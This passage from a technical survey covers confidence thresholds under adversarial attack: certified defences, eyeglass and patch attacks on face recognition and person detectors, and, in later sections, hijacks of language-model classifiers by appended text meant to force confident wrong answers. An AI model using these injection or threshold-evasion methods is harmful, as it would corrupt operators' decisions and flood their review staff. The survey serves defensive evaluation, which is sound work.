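Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried an attack that made the wrong class's margin as large as the budget allowed. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, the first detector still caught every successful attack, but the certified share fell from 76.4 to 9.0 per cent. Taking the largest of several estimates of L raised that share to 98 per cent. Across their tests, this change increased refusals of clean inputs by up to 7.3 percentage points and roughly doubled the running time.

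On ImageNet with the same budget, the attack changed the label of 14.1 per cent of images. The first detector missed about an eighth of these, so the attack succeeded undetected on 1.8 per cent of images. The detection rates are probably too high, because the attack was not directly designed to make the detector's own search fail, which is the obvious way to defeat this kind of test.

Adversarial training makes the second detector more practical. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, it cut the share of clean images refused from 93.6 to 32.2 per cent, while the detector still caught more than 99 per cent of attacks. L∞ attacks remain a problem, because with a budget of only 2/255 the second detector refused 90.5 per cent of clean images on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

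### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing limits how fast a classifier's output can change as its input changes, and it doesn't restrict the network's design. The operator adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and combines the answers. If two inputs are close, their noisy copies overlap heavily, so the combined answers can't differ much.

The usual version takes a vote, in which a copy classified with 51 per cent confidence counts as much as one with 99 per cent. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax scores instead. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a wrong class has an average score of e on the clean image. A change of L2 size R can raise that average to at most

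Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + R/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To reach an average confidence of τ, the attacker must therefore move the image by at least

σ · (Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(e)).

With σ = 0.25 and e = 0.05, an attacker must change the input by at least 0.41 to raise the wrong class to 50 per cent, and by at least 0.82 to raise it to 95 per cent.

This limit uses only the average score, so it has to allow for the worst case, a network that gives the class a score of 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. Kumar and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by also using how the scores are distributed. Suppose the correct class scores exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy. A network that gives only scores of 0 or 1 could not produce that result, and if the distribution were known perfectly, no finite change to the input could lower the average.

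In practice, the operator has only a sample of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, σ = 0.25 and the paper's allowance for sampling error, the average provably stays above 0.5 for changes of up to about 0.29. The simpler method guarantees this only for changes of up to about 0.03.

Kumar and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, allowing a 0.1 per cent chance that the sampling bounds would fail. Using the distribution gave clearly better guarantees than using the average alone. They tested only the lower limit on the predicted class's score, but that limit can also rule out confident errors. If the correct class's average score stays above 5 per cent, no wrong class can average 95 per cent, because the scores sum to one.

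They also found that the distance certified by ordinary vote-based smoothing had very little correlation with the network's softmax score. Many ImageNet photographs had a low score but a certified distance near the maximum of about 0.95, so a label can be very stable even when the network's confidence in it is low.

The guarantee applies to the average score, so the operator must use the smoothed classifier and compare its average with τ. The network underneath can still make a confident error on a single noisy copy. Smoothing is also slow. A vote-based version that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used as a detector, with about 500 noisy copies per image, took 3.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.19 seconds for their first detector.

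### Checking every possible input

The guarantees so far apply to one image at a time or require a limit on L for the whole network. Athavale and colleagues instead use a solver, a program that searches systematically for inputs that break a stated rule. Their rule is that if the network classifies any input with confidence above τ, every input within a given distance must have the same label. (They write the threshold as κ, but it is a probability rather than a margin.)

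This rule prevents confident adversarial errors. If an attacked image had a wrong label with confidence above τ, its correctly labelled original would be a neighbour with a different label, which the rule forbids. Athavale and colleagues note that without the confidence condition, only a network that gives every input the same label could satisfy the rule. Any other network has a decision boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close.

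To compare pairs of inputs, they place two copies of the network side by side and ask Marabou, an existing solver, for a pair that breaks the rule. If the solver proves that there is no such pair, the network is safe. Marabou can handle straight-line segments and maxima, but not softmax, so they approximate softmax in two steps:

1. They replace the probability of a class with the lowest value that its margin allows when there are n classes, the lower limit given earlier. The paper writes this limit with a log(n − 1) term, which has the wrong sign in two formulas but the correct one in the appendix's error calculation.
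2. Plotted against the margin, this limit is an S-shaped curve, which they replace with 35 straight segments that differ from it by at most 0.005.

The first step can lower the confidence by as much as

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

This error is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To prove the rule at threshold τ, the solver has to check the approximate network at τ minus the error. The proof works only if that value is above 0.5, so no τ is high enough for ten classes. Athavale and colleagues give the practical range as two to five classes.

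They tested networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people, including credit applicants and criminal defendants. For the credit network, the solver found violations at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the rule at 0.75. For the income and law-school networks, it proved the rule at every threshold above 0.5 in less than a minute. Those two networks have only two classes, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes only ties. A network that gave nearly everyone the same label would pass just as easily.

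The criminal-defendant network has three classes. The researchers asked whether changing a person's recorded ethnicity could change a confident prediction. The solver found a case in which it did, at a true confidence of 0.969. It took almost three hours to prove that this could not happen at a confidence above 0.999. Between those two values, the solver could not determine the answer because of the approximation.

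Stating the requirement as a logit margin would avoid the softmax problem, because the solver can already compare a logit with the highest of the others. A proof for every input with a margin above 4.60 would cover every input with more than 99 per cent confidence, whatever the number of classes. The solver would still have to search two copies of the whole network, which is already slow with 50 neurons.

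## Confidence thresholds in deployed systems

An operator sets a confidence threshold τ, the confidence a system must reach before it acts. Raising τ makes attacks harder when the attacker needs the system to act, and easier when the attacker needs it not to. For example, an attacker who wants to unlock another person's phone must get the face recognition system to accept a false match with confidence of at least τ, which is harder when τ is higher. An attacker who wants to walk past a security camera unnoticed only has to push the confidence of a correct detection below τ, so a higher τ helps.

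In the stop-sign example, "stop" starts with a margin of 4, and the attacker can shift the margin by 2 per unit of distance. If κ is the margin that corresponds to τ, the attacker must move the input a distance of (4 + κ)/2 to make the system act on "speed limit", but only (4 − κ)/2 to keep it from acting on "stop".

| Threshold τ | Distance to a confident "speed limit" | Distance to suppress "stop" |
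|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.42 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 3.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 3.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.98 | 3.95 | 0.05 |

The two distances always add up to 4, so a stricter threshold increases one and reduces the other by the same amount. If the threshold is above 0.982, the system ignores the stop sign even without an attack. The test of four commercial vision services counted both kinds of success, but it used only one threshold per service, so it could not show this trade-off.

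### Impersonating someone to a face recognition system

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) tested whether printed eyeglass frames could make a face-recognition network mistake one person for another. The researchers used two networks, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143, and computed the frames' colours with full knowledge of both. Three of the researchers wore the frames. They took 30 to 50 photographs per session, indoors and from a fixed distance. Without the frames, both networks identified all three correctly in every photograph.

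The table shows how often each wearer passed as the target, first when the system accepted the most probable name and then when that name's probability also had to exceed a threshold.

| People known to the network | Target | Success, no threshold | Success, with threshold | Mean confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| 10 | One of the researchers | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
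| 10 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 143 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

The threshold stopped the two weakest attacks completely and had no effect on the two strongest. An attack's mean confidence doesn't predict how many of its photographs will pass the threshold. The Jovovich attack had a slightly higher mean than the attack in the second row, but far fewer of its photographs passed.

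A threshold most easily removes low-confidence errors, such as those in the Powell attack. The attack's mean confidence of 0.08 includes the photographs that failed, so the 16.22 per cent that succeeded averaged at most about 50 per cent confidence. With 143 classes, a name can rank first even when its probability is low.

The same three people also wore frames designed to stop the networks from recognising them. Without a threshold, the frames worked in 80 to 100 per cent of photographs. Adding a threshold could only have helped the wearers, because it would have rejected some correct identifications as too uncertain without producing any new ones.

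*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Amazon Rekognition that show how much a threshold's protection depends on the quality of the attack. Rekognition compares two photographs and returns a confidence from 0 to 100 that they show the same person. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. Amazon does not publish the formula for this confidence, so it may not be a softmax probability.

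The attacker in this test knows nothing about the enrolled person. They submit 100 photographs of other faces, record the scores, and use them to construct a face that the service should accept. This face is not strictly an adversarial example, because the attacker builds a new image instead of slightly changing an existing one, but it has to pass the same threshold.

The table gives success rates on a standard collection of face photographs. The first row shows results for an earlier attack that Kim and colleagues reran on the current service. The attack in the second row adds better estimates of the enrolled face's position in the network's feature space, and the attack in the third also adds a better method of turning those estimates into an image.

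| Attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| Better estimates | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| Better estimates and images | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 99 cut the earlier attack's success rate by a factor of 64, but it cut the strongest attack's success rate by only 7 percentage points. An operator who had tested only the earlier attack would have concluded that a threshold of 99 solved the problem.

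Kim and colleagues traced the earlier attack's failure to a series of approximation errors. They estimated that an open-source network would accept one false match in a million at a similarity threshold of about 0.52. The earlier attack's faces averaged 0.33, and about 0.2 per cent passed. When the researchers removed the sources of error one by one, using full knowledge of a network, the average rose to 0.64 and more than 97 per cent passed.

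The attack needed more submitted photographs when the threshold was stricter. At thresholds of 80 and 90, success approached 100 per cent after about 60 photographs. At 99, it stayed low until about 50 photographs and then rose sharply. Success also varied more between systems at thresholds set for one false match in a million, ranging from 32.6 to 89.3 per cent on three open-source networks whose internals the attacker did not use.

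Some constructed faces scored higher than a genuine second photograph of the enrolled person, so raising the threshold far enough to reject those faces would also reject that person. Changing the network may be more effective. One network designed to organise faces differently from common open-source models reduced the attack's success rate to 0.13 per cent, although the attacker did not look for a surrogate model that matched it better.

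The researchers submitted the images directly to the service and did not test printed faces in front of a camera. A deployed system may also check whether a live person is in front of the camera. The constructed faces did not look like their targets to people, so a guard comparing the two photographs would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

### Disappearing from a person detector

An object detector gives each candidate box a confidence score, and the operator discards boxes that score below a threshold. To go unnoticed, an attacker needs every box around them to score below that threshold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* tested this kind of attack with patterned patches meant to be worn on clothing.

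The researchers trained a separate patch against each model, with full access to the model's internals, on 1,324 pictures that each showed one person. They then pasted each patch onto the middle of the person in 331 other pictures. The patch's sides were half as long as the shorter side of the box around the person.

Any patch hides part of the body, which may be enough to make a detector miss the person. To separate this from the effect of the pattern, the researchers counted only pictures in which the model still found the person when the patch was plain grey. The attack succeeded if no remaining box overlapped the person's true position well enough.

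The table gives the results for three detectors trained to recognise a fixed list of objects.

| Threshold | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO26s | YOLO11s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.7% | 40.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.25 | 49.8% | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.9% | 65.3% | 78.3% |
| 0.7 | 68.6% | 67.9% | 83.8% |

The attack succeeds more often at higher thresholds on all three detectors. The effect is much larger on GDINO-Base, an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever object the user names. Operators usually run such detectors at lower thresholds. Against GDINO-Base, the attack succeeded on 3.6 per cent of pictures at a threshold of 0.1, 22.5 per cent at 0.2, 54.9 per cent at 0.3 and 77.4 per cent at 0.4.

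On about two thirds of the pictures, the patch left YOLO11s with no correct box scoring 0.1 or higher, so lowering the threshold recovers few of the missed people. On GDINO-Base, most attacked pictures still had a correct box scoring between 0.1 and 0.4, and an operator could recover nearly all of these people by lowering the threshold to 0.1.

But the operator would also get more false alarms, which this measure of success does not count. A detector scores well if any of its boxes lands on the person, no matter how many others are wrong. The measure also leaves out people the detector misses even when the patch is plain grey, and a stricter threshold should increase their number. The true share of people that a camera overlooks is therefore higher than the attack success rate.

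A detector can also fail by reporting a box in the wrong place. On street scenes unlike those used to train the patch, the attack succeeded against GDINO-Base in 40.2 per cent of pictures at the detector's usual threshold of 0.3. The detector returned nothing in only 1.4 per cent of pictures, a box around the patch in 18.0 per cent, and a box somewhere else in 20.9 per cent. A stricter threshold might remove these false boxes but would not restore the correct one.

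The researchers consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because a later part of the system can detect that a box is missing. This is true when the system has already established that someone is there. But if a camera is checking whether a street is empty, no box is also the correct result for an empty street, so the system can't distinguish that from a hidden person.

The study also covers five small vision-language models that return a box in response to a written request. They give no confidence score, so their operators have no threshold to adjust. The patches defeated these models in 9.2 to 57.7 per cent of pictures.

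### Text classifiers and the review queue

Companies also use language models as classifiers, for instance to route complaints or decide whether a security warning is genuine. The model returns a probability for each allowed answer. The company's software accepts the top answer if its probability is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a person. An attacker who writes part of the input can add text that changes the answer to one the attacker chose, which researchers call a hijack.

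*JevBreak* reports attacks on seven such systems, using 240 examples from 16 tasks in areas including finance, law and customer support. The attacker could only append text to one field. The researchers tried to force every wrong answer in turn, which gave 990 attempts per system. Where a system had originally decided correctly, the attacks produced the chosen wrong answer in 31.6 to 99.4 per cent of attempts, depending on the system.

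The researchers then considered only decisions that a system had originally made with at least 0.85 confidence, and counted a hijack only if the wrong answer also reached 0.85. On four systems, attacks hijacked 0.3 to 4.9 per cent of these decisions. One of the four, clef, had given the attacker's chosen answer in 69.1 per cent of all attempts, so the threshold stopped most attacks on it. Attacks turned about one confident decision in five into a confident error on decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5.

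The differences come from the systems' confidence in hijacked answers. The median confidence in these answers was between 0.61 and 0.75 on the systems where the threshold worked, and 0.99 on GLiNER2.5. Without an attack, GLiNER2.5 answered 65 per cent of the examples correctly, while the other six systems answered at least 90 per cent correctly.

The low figures probably make the threshold look more effective than it is. The search stopped as soon as the system selected the wrong answer, without trying to raise its confidence in that answer. The results are therefore the text equivalent of adversarial examples that barely cross the decision boundary, which a threshold is good at stopping. An attack that kept searching for the most confident error, as MaxConfidence does, would do at least as well with the same search and might do much better.

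Original confidence was also an unreliable guide to which decisions were safe from hijacking. On the JEV models, the hijack rate fell from 62 per cent for the closest decisions to 21 per cent for the clearest, but on gpt-6-luna it was still 84 per cent for the clearest quarter.

Unsuccessful attacks also pushed 66 to 91 per cent of the confident decisions they targeted into review. Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a day and its staff review 500 of them. An attacker who submits 1,000 cases that the system would normally have accepted adds 660 to 910 to the queue, which more than doubles the staff's work without changing any answers. These extra reviews were a by-product of attacks with another aim, so an attacker who deliberately lowered confidence in correct answers, as the calibration attacks described earlier do, might add even more.

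Raising the threshold lets fewer hijacks through but sends more attacked cases to staff. If a long queue leads staff to approve cases without reading them, the attacker can also gain from the errors the threshold had stopped.

### Why good ranking does not mean good blocking

Applied to confidence, the ranking score used earlier for detectors is the share of random pairs in which the hijacked answer has lower confidence than the clean one. This score does not measure how many hijacks a threshold would stop, and a threshold must stop them while refusing only a few clean answers.

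Suppose a classifier gives 100 clean answers, 80 with confidence 0.99, 15 with 0.90 and 5 with 0.60. Every hijacked answer has confidence 0.95. A hijacked answer is less confident than 80 of the 100 clean ones, so the ranking score is 0.80. An operator willing to refuse 5 per cent of clean answers can set the threshold anywhere between 0.60 and 0.90, but every hijacked answer will pass. Stopping the hijacked answers requires a threshold above 0.95, which also refuses 20 per cent of clean answers.

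There is a simple limit on what the ranking score can reveal. Let α be the share of clean answers that the threshold refuses and q the share of hijacks that it misses. Each missed hijack is more confident than all the refused clean answers, so it loses at least a share α of its comparisons. The ranking score can therefore be no higher than

1 − αq.

If the threshold refuses 5 per cent of clean answers, it can miss every hijack while the ranking score is as high as 0.95.

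Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, found such a gap in practice. They attacked systems that sort news articles into four topics, and set each threshold using 100 clean articles so that at most 5 per cent of them would trigger an alarm. They then tested several added texts on 200 other articles. One made no claim about confidence, and another aimed to make the system confident in the wrong topic.

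| System | Hijacked by the ordinary text | Hijacks missed | Hijacked by the confidence-seeking text | Hijacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Ranking answers by confidence separated hijacks from clean answers fairly well in both cases, with scores of 0.80 to 0.91 for the ordinary text and 0.70 to 0.79 for the other. Most clean answers had almost full confidence, so a hijack with slightly less still ranked below them. But the few clean answers with the lowest confidence determined the threshold, which was between 0.62 and 0.70.

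The figures for the ordinary text are rough. With 100 articles and a 5 per cent target, the threshold is the confidence of the fifth least confident answer, so a different sample could easily change it. The intervals for the share of hijacks missed in individual systems run from 21 to 100 per cent. The result for the confidence-seeking text is much firmer. In another run, with a threshold set on different articles, the gate still missed 92 to 96 per cent of the hijacks this text caused.

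When Yao and colleagues chose the text for the confidence it produced on open-bosun, one of the other systems, the median confidence was 0.98 for hijacks and 0.91 for clean answers. An alarm triggered by low confidence would therefore have refused the clean answers first.

Asking for a second opinion did not help either. When the confidence-seeking text hijacked a model, a second model given the same article also chose the attacker's topic 99 to 100 per cent of the time. The original model chose it every time when asked again in different words.

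The results for gpt-6-luna suggest that a confidence threshold protects less well against attacks that aim for high confidence. In *JevBreak*, the search for attacks did not try to pass a threshold, and a threshold of 0.85 still left about one confident decision in five open to a confident hijack. When Yao and colleagues selected text for high confidence, the system's median confidence in hijacked answers was 0.98, so a threshold of 0.85 would have let at least half of them through. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differ.

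Yao and colleagues cite two other tests of thresholds on similar systems. Hu and colleagues found that 13.8 per cent of attacked requests still led to a wrong automated action when the system required a confidence of at least 0.8. Azizi and colleagues found that sending 5 per cent of clean traffic to review lowered the average rate at which attacks got past a safety filter only from 60.1 to 56.7 per cent.

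### Hiding the score from users

An operator needs confidence scores to set a threshold, but an attacker who sees those scores can tell whether each attempt is getting closer to the threshold. The attack on Rekognition depends on the scores. Kim and colleagues therefore discuss hiding them, but warn that employees and developers with access to the raw responses could still use them.

*JevBreak* gives some indication of how hiding the confidence score might affect attacks. The success rate against gpt-6-luna fell from 88.2 to 76.5 per cent when the researchers attacked it through a chat interface that returned no probabilities. The attacker estimated the missing probabilities by asking each question nine times. The two interfaces also gave the model different instructions, so the missing probabilities may explain only part of the fall.

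The paper also compares cases by whether the attacker could see early progress. Rounding hid early progress when the wrong answer started below 0.01 and another answer had at least 0.99. On JEV 1.13, attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of cases with visible progress and 26 per cent of those without. On gpt-6-luna, there was almost no difference. The cases without visible progress were also those in which the system started out most certain, which should make them harder to attack anyway.

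Hiding the confidence score probably makes attacks slower and more expensive, but it does not stop an attacker who doesn't need the score. For example, Yao and colleagues wrote their confidence-seeking text without querying any model.

### What a deployment test should report

Evaluators testing a deployed system should state the confidence threshold and report the shares of inputs that the system acted on correctly, acted on wrongly, and did not act on, with separate figures for clean and attacked inputs. The clean-input figures show how the threshold affects normal use. The figures for attacked inputs show how many confident errors get through and how much extra work reviewers receive.

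A single success rate can hide how often an attack sends inputs to review. Suppose two systems each make confident errors on 5 per cent of attacked inputs. The first answers 90 per cent correctly and sends 5 per cent to review, while the second answers 15 per cent correctly and sends 80 per cent to review. An attacker could fill the second system's review queue much more easily than the first's. If a system has no reviewers, the low-confidence inputs may be users who are locked out or people who go undetected, so researchers also need to report what happens to those inputs.

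For a detector, the clean results should include false alarms as well as missed objects, because the lowest threshold will always look best if only missed objects are counted. Results at several thresholds are more useful than results at one, because the operator may later change the setting. The report should also give the number of clean inputs used to set the threshold, since a 5 per cent limit set on 100 inputs depends on only about five of them.

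Test results can change when the supplier updates the model. JEV 1.14 resisted 107 attacks that had worked on JEV 1.13, but was vulnerable to 57 that the older version had resisted. A report should therefore name the version tested, and the operator should repeat the test after an update.

An evaluation report must also state the attacker's goal. A search that stops at the first wrong label gives little evidence about whether an attacker could reach 99 per cent confidence in a wrong label. Neither kind of attack tests whether an attacker could make the system withhold a correct answer or fill its review queue. The evaluator should run a separate attack for each outcome that would harm the operator, and state whether the attacker knew the threshold, could see the scores, and kept searching until the score was on the desired side of the threshold.
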